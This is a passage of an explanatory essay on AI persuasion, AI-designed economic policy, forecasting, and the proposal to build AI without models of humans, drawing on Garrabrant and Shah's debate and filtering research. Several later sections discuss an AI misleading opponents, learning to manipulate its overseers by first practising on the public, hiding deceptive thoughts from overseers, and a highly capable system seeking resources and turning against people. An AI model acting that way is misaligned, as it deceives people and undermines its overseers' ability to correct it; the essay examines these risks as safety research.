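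But the reason they lost fits Narayanan and Kapoor's theory surprisingly well. They think machines have a big advantage where human slowness is the problem, and the AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write at human speed. Their mistake may have been assuming that slowness doesn't limit people at persuasion. The tie at human speed also roughly fits the evolutionary argument, since our ancestors never had to argue with anyone who could produce 300 words in a second.

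Their prediction also covered only persuasion against people's own interest. People give up nothing by changing their minds about a UK policy, and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus, so neither experiment settles whether the prediction is right. Critics also point to suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases are very serious, but they don't show how often AI has such an effect, or whether a person in its place would have had less of one.

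In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. This suggests that people can be persuaded against their own interest, because someone who can't spot false claims can be talked into a bad purchase as well as a good one. However, the experiments gave people little reason to check claims, and they might check more carefully if their savings were at stake.

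Listeners' attention and memory could also limit persuasion, and the case for that limit is stronger. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive conversations were long and full of facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have them outside a paid survey. In the later follow-up, the AI's lead over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. A campaign that got one conversation with each voter in January would keep little of its advantage by November. Nobody has yet measured the effect of continuing the conversations every week until the vote.

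## Politics and policy: votes, forecasts and long plans

A politician who can't persuade voters can still offer them a policy they like better. Two research groups have trained AI systems to design such policies. One group trained its system on simulated people that imitated human players, while the other used simulated people that had learned everything from scratch.

### Democratic AI: designing a rule that wins votes

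In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), groups of four people played an investment game for money. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three received an equal amount each, from 2 to 10 coins depending on the group. Players could keep their coins or put some into a shared fund, which grew by 60%. A rule then divided the fund among them.

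Suppose the player with 10 coins puts in 5, and three players with 2 coins each put in everything. The 11 coins grow to 17.6, and the payouts depend on the rule:

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Coin rule: in proportion to the coins a player put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Effort rule: in proportion to the share of their own coins a player put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

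Under equal shares, a player who puts in a coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, so contributions fall over time. The effort rule encourages poorer players to contribute, but here it returns only half of what the richer player put in. When people played under this rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more but the richer ones didn't, so the fund stayed small.

Koster and colleagues trained a system to find a more popular rule:

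1. They collected games from about 4,000 pilot participants and trained neural networks to predict how many coins a person would put in next.
2. They found that people mostly voted for whichever rule had paid them more relative to their starting coins, and programmed the simulated players to vote that way.
3. Another network divided the fund in simulated games and adjusted itself to win more votes against the effort rule, which had beaten the other hand-made rules in simulation. It went through 10,000 updates of 2,048 votes each, or about 20 million votes.
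4. New people tried the result, and their games went into the next round of training.

The system couldn't have practised on people directly, because collecting 20 million votes would have taken far too long and cost too much. In the final tests, people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which one to play under again.

| Rival | Vote for the AI's rule |
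|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66% of 776 |
| Coin rule | 61% of 740 |
| Effort rule | 55% of 1,744 |
| Trained human referees | 63% of 244 |
| Rule trained without records of human play | 57% of 736 |

The AI's rule resembled the effort rule, but it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. It did not reliably beat the effort rule in the most unequal groups. The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

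The last row of the table gives a rough idea of how much the human data mattered. For that rival, Koster and colleagues replaced the imitated players with "rational" ones, which changed their contributions in whatever direction earned them more. The system then learned to pay the poorer players, who outnumbered the rich by three to one, and neglect the richer one. This might have won votes, but the richer human players quickly stopped contributing, and the group as a whole earned less. When all four players started with 10 coins, the two rules were about equally popular.

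In this game, a ban on records of human play would turn an even contest into a defeat by 57 to 43, but would make no difference when everyone started out equal. A complete ban might worsen the result further, because the rational players still voted in a way the researchers had learned from people.

An election is also much harder to win than this vote. The players had tried both rules before choosing, and they had no parties, no campaign and no way to vote strategically. Koster and colleagues say their results don't support letting AI make policy without human intervention.

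### The AI Economist: learning taxes from scratch

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small simulated economy in which four workers collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. The workers differ in skill, and all want coins but dislike labour. A planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets in each of ten tax periods, and the workers share the revenue equally.

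The planner tries to maximize

equality × productivity,

where productivity is the total income earned and equality is 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Compared with no taxes, the planner's taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. This raised the product by roughly 31%, since 1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31.

Both the workers and the planner start out knowing nothing about the economy. In a second paper called *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) explain that they can't simply start training everyone at once, because a worker who hasn't yet learned to earn a living may find that labour and taxes make any work a loss, and stop trying. The researchers therefore phase in the costs of labour first and taxes later. They begin with highly random tax rates, so that the workers learn to respond to many different schedules before the planner starts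 looking for a good one. The workers and the planner then keep adapting to each other.

In the 2020 simulations, the planner scored 16% higher than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. If the first 100 coins of income in a period are taxed at 50% and the rest at 10%, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in tax. One who earns 200 in the first period and nothing in the second pays 50 + 10 = 60. The workers needed no examples of human tax avoidance, because the incentive follows from the tax schedule.

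The researchers then tested the taxes on people in the United States, who played in groups of four and earned about $11 each for half an hour. One batch had 58 people and another had 57. Each person was meant to play under four systems: no taxes, a version of US federal taxes, Saez's formula, and a tax schedule the AI had learned.

In the first batch, the AI's schedule did about as well as Saez's formula on equality times productivity. The only alternative it significantly beat was having no taxes. In the second batch, it beat all three alternatives on a welfare measure that gives more weight to people with fewer coins. That is a respectable result for a system that had learned nothing from people, but two small batches judged by different measures are weak evidence.

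The 16% lead belonged to a planner that could change its taxes every period. People played under a fixed schedule that had been no more than competitive with Saez's formula in simulation, so their results don't show that the lead disappeared. The researchers also removed trading, because they couldn't design an interface that people found usable. They made a small use of human data too, dividing the income limits of the tax brackets by three because people earned less than the simulated workers.

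The simulated workers' behaviour clearly didn't carry over. People blocked each other's access to wood and stone, and sometimes trapped each other in corners, whereas the simulated workers had learned not to waste time on this. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the lack of trading was partly responsible, since a player who can't buy wood from a neighbour has less reason to let the neighbour collect it.

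### Later experiments

The Democratic AI group kept using simulated players that imitated humans. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which a planner hands out resources from a common pool and four players decide how much to give back. Whatever they return grows by 40%. If they return too little, the pool runs out and the game ends.

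The researchers tested four planners on 640 people, with 40 groups under each. When the planner gave everyone the same amount, 5% of games lasted the full 40 rounds with all four players still receiving something. When it gave players amounts in proportion to what they had last returned, 60% of games lasted, but always with at least one player shut out. Under the AI planner, 65% of games lasted, just over half of them with all four players still receiving something. Players also took home about 150% more than under the proportional planner, and the amounts they took home were more equal.

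The AI planner did this by cutting off players who returned too little and then letting them back in. It also became less generous when the pool was low. Koster and colleagues credit its success to the simulated players, whose games looked almost exactly like those of real people. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the planner and was easier to explain, and players preferred it.

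The work on taxes also moved towards using data. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) presents a follow-up to the AI Economist as a proof of concept, and doesn't endorse the resulting policies for real use. David Parkes, who worked on the AI Economist, later reviewed both kinds of research with members of the Democratic AI group in *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025).

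### When people react to the policy

Voters and taxpayers change their behaviour when they learn about a policy, so a model that described them well beforehand may be wrong afterwards. The rules of a game such as chess don't change in response to predictions. A player can even publish an equilibrium strategy without being worse off, because its minimax guarantee still holds against an opponent who has read it.

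The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to economic forecasting in 1976, and it is now called the *Lucas critique*. One of his examples was inflation. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so it seemed that a government could create jobs by letting prices rise. But part of that pattern depended on inflation surprising people. If a government raises prices every year on purpose, workers and firms come to expect it, and the extra jobs disappear. The old data accurately described how people behaved under a different policy, but their behavior changed when the policy did.

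Perdomo and colleagues gave a mathematical account of a related problem in 2020, under the name *performative prediction*. Their starting point is that publishing a prediction can change what it predicts. Write D(p) for the way people behave after a forecaster publishes p. A forecast p* is a *stable point* if

p* = the p with the lowest average error when people behave according to D(p*).

In other words, once people have reacted to the forecast, the forecaster has no reason to revise it.

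Suppose a candidate would win 54% of the vote if the forecast were 50%, but supporters become complacent when the forecast looks good. Each extra point in the forecast costs the candidate half a point:

result = 54 − 0.5 × (forecast − 50).

A forecast of 54 produces a result of 52. If the forecaster publishes 52 next time, the result is 53, and after that 52.5. The forecasts settle at about 52.7, the stable point. If voters react three times as strongly, each extra point in the forecast lowers the result by 1.5 points. A forecast of 54 then produces 48, a forecast of 48 produces 57, and 57 produces 43.5. A stable point still exists at 51.6, but a forecaster who keeps correcting the last mistake moves further from it each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated correction works if people's reactions are weak enough and the measure of error is well behaved.

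Voters may also prefer to back a winner. In the extreme case, every forecast would be self-fulfilling, much as every number is an equilibrium in Keynes's beauty contest. A system rewarded only for accuracy could then decide who wins the election and get a perfect score.

Both research groups addressed this problem. The Democratic AI researchers collected games played under many different rules, including earlier versions of the AI's rules, and collected more after each new version. This kept the data up to date, but it was practical only because a session took less than half an hour. A government that waited for people to adjust to each new tax would need years to collect each round of data.

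Zheng and colleagues claim that the AI Economist doesn't suffer from the Lucas critique, because its workers adapt to every new tax. Their simulation illustrates why this adaptation matters. Saez's formula needs an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. An ordinary statistical analysis of the simulated workers' past incomes estimated this at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Much of the gap arose because the workers affected each other. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorer workers who sold them earned less.

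But the claim holds only if real people adapt as the simulated workers do. A simulated worker trained to maximize coins minus labour will find new ways to avoid a tax, but it won't resent the tax, vote against it or move to another country unless the programmers included those possibilities. Simulation avoids the problem of human data going out of date when a policy changes, but its assumptions about people can be wrong from the start.

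### Long plans in a noisy world

Even a perfect model of how people react might be of little use to someone planning decades ahead. According to one argument, AI's advantage over people will shrink in long-range strategy because distant outcomes depend on too many unpredictable events. AI might then far surpass people at engineering but have little advantage over them in running a company. On this view, the fair comparison is between an AI chief executive and a human one who uses AI for well-defined tasks such as writing software.

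A simple model shows how a skilled forecaster's advantage could fade over time. Suppose a party's popularity drifts around a long-run average, and each year it keeps 80% of its distance from that average and receives a random shock. Someone who knows its exact popularity today can predict 64% of the variation one year ahead (0.8² = 0.64), 11% five years ahead and 1% ten years ahead, which is barely better than always predicting the average.

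Long plans are also hard to learn by trial and error. If an untrained system has a 5% chance of ruining the plan at each step, only about 0.6% of its attempts will get through 100 steps (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). AlphaZero could play millions of games and try different moves from the same position, but nobody can rerun a decade of politics to see what changing one speech would have done.

Supporters of the argument also cite Swedish army test scores, on which politicians and chief executives do less well than people in professions such as medicine. They say that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders should have the highest scores.

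This last piece of evidence is weak. Parties and companies choose leaders for charm, connections and ambition as well as intelligence, so the leaders they choose are less intelligent on average than if they selected for intelligence alone. Intelligence could therefore matter a great deal to a leader's success even if leaders are not the most intelligent people.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the use of chaos theory. The starting point stops mattering in systems that stay within limits, like the party's popularity in the example, but wealth and technology have no limit near enough to matter. Suppose two countries start equally rich and one grows by 7% a year and the other by 5%. After 30 years, the first is about 76% richer, even if nobody could have predicted any of the elections or inventions in between. A planner can therefore aim to accumulate resources without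 knowing what it will use them for.

Defenders of the argument reply that such trends are simple, so people can follow them as well as an AI can. That seems true of noticing a trend, but growing faster than a competitor takes skill, and that skill helps every year.

Another objection is that if noise made extra intelligence useless for long-range strategy, great generals and company founders should do no better than mediocre ones. A defender of the argument could reply that the best human strategists are already close to the point where more intelligence stops helping, but noise implies only that such a point exists, not that it lies at human level.

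An AI could also avoid long plans. A system that reconsiders its position every week needs good forecasts for the next few weeks, the range where AI should do best according to the argument. The argument is therefore much stronger against a detailed 20-year plot than against a system that keeps taking small advantages as they come up.

Noise also affects how useful human data is. If nobody can predict public opinion ten years ahead, a system planning that far out loses little by being barred from using records of past opinion. The same records could be very valuable to a system planning for next month.

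### Forecasting tournaments

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, that AI won't do much better than trained people, is easier to test. Forecasting tournaments usually score a yes-or-no question with the Brier score,

(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

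ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with the public and with *superforecasters*, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. By October 2025, the models had overtaken the public but not the superforecasters. Adjusted for question difficulty, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. These scores are roughly equivalent to always giving what actually happened a 72% chance and a 68% chance, respectively.

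A system from the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants, most of them human, in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, which asked for forecasts on 60 questions.

These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but only weakly support it, because AI systems that are still catching up with the best people can't show how far those people could be surpassed. If scores levelled off near the superforecasters' while the models kept improving at other things, there would be stronger evidence of a ceiling. The results are also about a year old, and a trend line from October 2025 projected that the models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

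All of the leading systems relied on human data. Mantic's system divided each question among models trained on human writing, from companies including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Some entries on ForecastBench also received the current forecast from a prediction market, so they could copy the human crowd.

A system with no human data would have no record of how often governments lose elections or how far off polls tend to be. If it answered 50% to every political question, it would score 0.25, about three times as bad as the superforecasters' score. It might still do well on some of ForecastBench's other questions, which ask about things like the temperature.

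## What excluding human data removes, and how systems learn about people anyway

A forecaster with no human data would have to answer 50% to every question about elections until it received some results. After a few hundred elections, it could estimate how often governments lose. Excluding human data may therefore make a system less useful only at first. In 2021 Scott Garrabrant, who had helped develop the proposal to build AI without human models, discussed the proposal at length with Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind.

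### What the task demands

Shah suggested rating AI systems from 0 to 10 by how much they model people. He thinks the rating depends mainly on a system's task, and much less on who supplies the feedback in training. If human judges reward a system for correct answers in physics, it can learn physics without learning much about the judges. But a system that sells insurance has to model its customers, whoever trains it.

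Garrabrant persuaded him to add a qualification. Judges can score a system's results or the process that produced them. A result in physics is right or wrong whoever judges it, but any score for reasoning may depend on the judge, so a system that learns from such scores would also learn about people. Shah guessed that feedback on process might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but would add only about 1% for a sales or marketing system, because those tasks already require so much of that information. He made up the numbers to illustrate the point.

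The GameTalk experiments fit Shah's view. The model learned to mislead its opponent in rock-paper-scissors because the task rewarded it for doing so, and no human judge took part.

Garrabrant's main argument is about oversight. The 2019 essay claimed that modelling people is close to manipulating them. One reader objected that a police program for predicting which crimes detectives will solve is hardly close to a program that plans the perfect crime. By 2021 Garrabrant had clarified that "close" should mean hard for an overseer to tell apart.

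If researchers can see roughly what a system is thinking about, they can treat any thought about people as a warning sign when the system is only supposed to think about physics. When its job requires it to think about people, they have to distinguish attempts to help them from attempts to fool them, which use much the same knowledge. Garrabrant thinks that 20 years of hard work might make it possible to check for thoughts about people, but sees no hope of checking whether those thoughts are helpful or deceptive.

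Shah agrees that the second check is harder, but he is much more optimistic about oversight. He also sees a risk in doing without human feedback on process. The system would have to discover, through something like evolution, how to reason, and the result could be alien and hard to understand. Garrabrant accepts that this danger is real and doesn't claim to know which danger is greater. He wants researchers to work on both.

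Garrabrant and Shah disagree most about whether AI without human models could be enough to get humanity safely through the arrival of advanced AI. Garrabrant gives this a small but non-negligible probability. Shah considers the usual approach, with human feedback, more than a hundred times as likely to work. Neither offers much evidence for these estimates, and both say the estimates come largely from how optimistic they are about AI safety in general.

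### Does ignorance of people always cost performance?

In a 2019 comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, Shah argued that avoiding human models necessarily loses a lot of performance. He measures the information a developer must give a system in *bits*, each of which halves the number of goals the system might pursue. If there are 1,024 possible goals, ten bits pick out the right one. If the developer can supply only seven of those bits without describing what people want, eight goals remain and the system has no way to choose among them. Shah concludes that the most useful systems will be those that receive the most bits about what people want, and such systems will understand people very well.

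He adds that safety measures such as an off switch or a penalty for large side effects appear to need no model of humans only because they aren't meant to make the system useful.

"Necessarily" is too strong for Go, because the rules supply all the information a system needs, and AlphaGo Zero played better without human games. Shah himself cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as superhuman scientific work that doesn't involve modelling people. But he would bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without learning from people, because imitating human reasoning is so much easier than rediscovering it. His objection is strongest for the tasks most people would want a general assistant to do, where the goal is whatever the user has in mind.

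If the loss is large, the proposal also has a political problem, because developers who adopted it would have weaker products than their competitors. Shah thinks developers could adopt it only if the whole world coordinated, or if one careful developer were so far ahead that it could accept a weaker product.

### Filtering a subject out of the training text

Developers can already keep a language model largely ignorant of a scientific subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing biology that might help somebody build a weapon from the training text. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list compiled from 24,453 relevant documents. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered model knew much less about biological threats, and the researchers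 found no loss in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the model what it had missed, but filtering remained effective through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps. This matters for excluding human data because other safeguards tend to hide knowledge that a model still has, while filtering prevents it from learning most of that knowledge.

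Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the models trained on token-filtered data did about as well as guessing, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

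Filtering also worked better on larger models, which is encouraging if you worry that more capable systems will infer what was removed. But even the largest of these models was tiny by current standards.

### Why people are harder to filter out

Documents about dangerous viruses usually contain words that a filter can search for, such as "pathogen", but no list of words identifies the documents that teach a model about people. For example, a complaint about a late parcel shows what makes customers angry, and the reply shows what calms them down. A filter strict enough to catch both would remove most of what people have written.

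O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is suited to removing precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text. It has worked less well for tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers found that models trained on text without toxic and harmful content were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on everything. Persuasion draws on some precise facts, but also on a general sense of how people react, which comes from throughout the training text.

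Even small amounts of leaked data can matter too. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that Radford had worked on, learned some basic French, apparently from occasional French phrases and sentences in the English documents its developers trained it on.

A developer could go further and exclude all prose, but the remaining code and technical designs would still reflect what their human authors knew about people. A program that shows "Are you sure?" before deleting a file implies that users delete things by mistake, and an online shop's code may show a countdown clock because customers buy more in a hurry. In building designs, fire exits often open outwards because a frightened crowd pushes against the door.

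Shah and colleagues turned this into a method in 2019. Without being told anything or watching anyone, a robot that finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room can infer that the people there have been taking care not to knock it over, and so probably want it intact.

One critic of Kumar and Garrabrant's essay extended this idea, arguing that nearly every concept we use is implicitly human, except perhaps those of fundamental physics. A defender replied that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, such as manipulation, not to remove every trace of humanity. This seems a good reply, because a system can know which way a fire exit opens and still be far from knowing how to persuade a guard to unlock one. But the critic also warned that a developer who tries hard to keep human models out of a system may leave its remaining knowledge of people scattered and hard to find. That would remove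 the advantage Garrabrant cares about most, because overseers could no longer tell when the system was modeling people.

Filtering can't stop a model from using what somebody tells it, either. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of the subject, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood both further training and such a passage.

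That weakness is serious for knowledge of people, because any conversation can contain such a passage. For example, someone who asks for help with a letter to their boss may well explain that the boss is vain and hates surprises.

A more modest plan is to withhold only some information about people, or about the training process. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* proposes this for a system that learns to predict what its human judges would say instead of answering their questions honestly. The missing information is meant to make predicting the judges harder to learn than answering honestly. But if the system kept learning about its judges, it might eventually find them easy to predict, and the protection could wear off.

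### Simulated people

A developer can have a system practise on simulated people instead of real ones. El and Zou did this with customers played by a language model. How much the system learns this way depends on how accurate the simulation is.

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions as that person. The model's answers matched the person's on about 69% of the questions in a large social survey. When the real people took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The model matched people's answers about 85% as often as they matched their own (0.69/0.81 ≈ 0.85).

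In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. They further trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did.

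Neither result shows that a simulation would react to a new kind of manipulation as a person would. Survey answers are fairly stable, and participants in Centaur's experiments mostly made choices without anyone trying to change their minds.

*Human Choice Prediction in Language-Based Persuasion Games* (2025) describes a closer test, using a dataset of 87,000 decisions by people whom artificial agents tried to influence with messages. The researchers trained a model on people's reactions to one set of agents and tested its predictions for a different set. Adding simulated decision-makers to the training improved its accuracy by 7.1% in the most difficult 15% of cases. So simulation can help a model predict how people will respond to persuaders they haven't met yet, but these researchers still started from a large number of human decisions.

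All of these simulations contain human data, so practising against them breaks a strict ban on such data even if the system never reads human writing. Simulated people built without human data, like the workers in the AI Economist, are allowed under the ban, but they can behave quite unlike real people.

### Rewards from people's reactions

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton expect future agents to learn mostly from what happens when they act, and less from human text. The rewards would come from measurable results. A health assistant might try to improve a user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a cooking assistant might learn from the user's report of how a cake tasted.

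This plan replaces one kind of human data with another, because a report that a cake was delicious records what somebody said. If the assistant is rewarded for such reports, it can earn more reward by baking better cakes or by getting the user to praise bad ones. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about this problem with approval, and it arises here even without any training on human text.

Silver and Sutton also see a safety benefit. If a system starts doing harm, people will show concern, and the developers or the system can adjust the reward before the harm gets out of control. To do this itself, the system has to recognise human concern, which requires some model of people. A developer who excludes human data as thoroughly as possible would give up this kind of self-correction.

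### The price of trial and error

A system in public use can try different messages and keep those that work. Suppose one message persuades 10% of the people who read it and another persuades 12%. A standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists. The number of people it needs for each message is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

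where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With 0.10 and 0.12, this gives about 3,800 people per message, or more than 7,600 in all. If the better message persuades only 11%, the test needs about 14,700 people per message, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

In self-play, another game requires only computing time, and AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second during its three-day run. A nine-minute conversation with a paid volunteer, however, costs about £1.80, so a single comparison between the 10% and 12% messages would cost about £14,000.

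A service with a million users a day could run about 130 such comparisons daily without paying anyone to take part. It could learn faster than the formula implies by testing several features of a message at once, or by sending more users the message that seems to be winning. The cost of live learning is therefore a barrier for a small developer, but not for a large platform that lets its system learn from its users.

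A system would find it harder to learn to manipulate its own overseers by trial and error than to learn to manipulate the public. There may be only a dozen overseers, and they would probably notice long before the system had tried thousands of messages. But it could practise on the public first and then use what it learned on its overseers, so keeping it away from the public also protects the overseers.

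### Learning a lot from a little

Shah raised another difficulty in his discussion with Garrabrant. He thinks a system that does science without human models would be relatively safe if it were only somewhat more intelligent than people. But a far more intelligent system with its own goals would probably seek resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It might then learn about them very quickly and turn against them.

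A calculation shows why a good reasoner might not need thousands of trials. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors throws rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, and a program is equally unsure whether it faces this opponent or one who throws at random. Each throw provides, on average,

½ ln(½ ÷ ⅓) + ½ ln(¼ ÷ ⅓) ≈ 0.059

units of evidence. To be 95% sure, the program needs odds of 19 to 1, or ln 19 ≈ 2.94 units, which takes about 50 throws. If it had to pick the right habit out of a million equally likely ones, each as easy to rule out as random play, it would need only about 285 throws. The number of possibilities hardly matters, because each throw multiplies the odds.

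In simple games, a program can learn to predict people within a few hundred rounds. In a 2020 experiment, Lei Wang and colleagues had 52 people each play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that predicted their next throw from their earlier ones. It beat more than 95% of them. The program needed no prior information about human psychology and only searched for repeated patterns.

Other evidence is mixed. Strouse and colleagues trained a program to play a cooking game without human data, and it adapted to human partners in games that lasted a minute. Calvano's pricing programs adapted to new competitors much faster than they had first learned to set prices, but they could still have needed tens of thousands of periods. None of these programs reasoned about people the way a much more intelligent system might.

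Rock-paper-scissors is also unusually easy to learn from. There are three possible moves, the result is immediate, and the same opponent plays again a few seconds later. In persuasion, hearing one argument can change how a person responds to the next, and a change of mind may not show for weeks. The calculation also assumes that the true habit is on the program's list. A system with no concept of losing face may not identify it as the reason a negotiator rejects a good offer, even after observing many rejections.

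A more intelligent system should make a better list and learn more from each observation, but it can't recover by reasoning a fact that the observations don't reflect. In the lever game, even a perfect reasoner would have to watch people to learn which of ten equally good levers they favour, though watching a few dozen strangers would probably be enough.

### What stays out

Exclusion removes a great deal at the start. What it removes lastingly depends mostly on what the developer allows after training.

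| What the system lacks at the start | What would bring it back | What would keep it out |
|---|---|---|
| A human language | Text, or long contact with speakers | No text and no conversation |
| Arbitrary conventions | Watching people follow them | No observation of people |
| How often people accept an offer or message | Results from many users | No learning from users' choices |
| One person's habits | Repeated dealings with that person | No memory from one meeting to the next |
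| What its evaluators overlook | Feedback on which answers passed | Scoring that doesn't depend on their judgment |

The last row is the hardest to secure. Kumar and Garrabrant recognised that even if a system never learns from its evaluators' reactions, developers will still reject bad versions and keep those that look good.

The restrictions in the last column would make some systems much less useful. A developer can stop a system from updating itself once it is in use, but a system with no memory, no conversation and no access to users' choices would be useless as a salesperson and fairly poor as an assistant. It could still design computer chips or search for proofs. Leaving out human data also hurts performance least on these tasks, so the protection sacrifices the least usefulness in systems that had little need to understand people anyway.

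Keeping a system ignorant of people can still help, even if the ignorance is temporary. A system that has to learn manipulation by trial and error will probably be bad at it at first, and its early attempts may alert its overseers. Excluding human data also tends to fail for different reasons from other safety measures. For example, teaching a system human values could fail because the system misunderstood them, but that wouldn't necessarily affect a measure that relies on the system knowing little about people. Suppose a developer has three measures, each with a 60% chance of working in an accident, and any one of them is enough. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If they always fail together, the chance is only 60%.

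Shah said he wouldn't put resources into research on AI without human models, but he thinks it is worth steering AI towards work such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing. That would limit what systems learn about people both during and after training, provided developers didn't later give the same systems a job that depends on pleasing customers.
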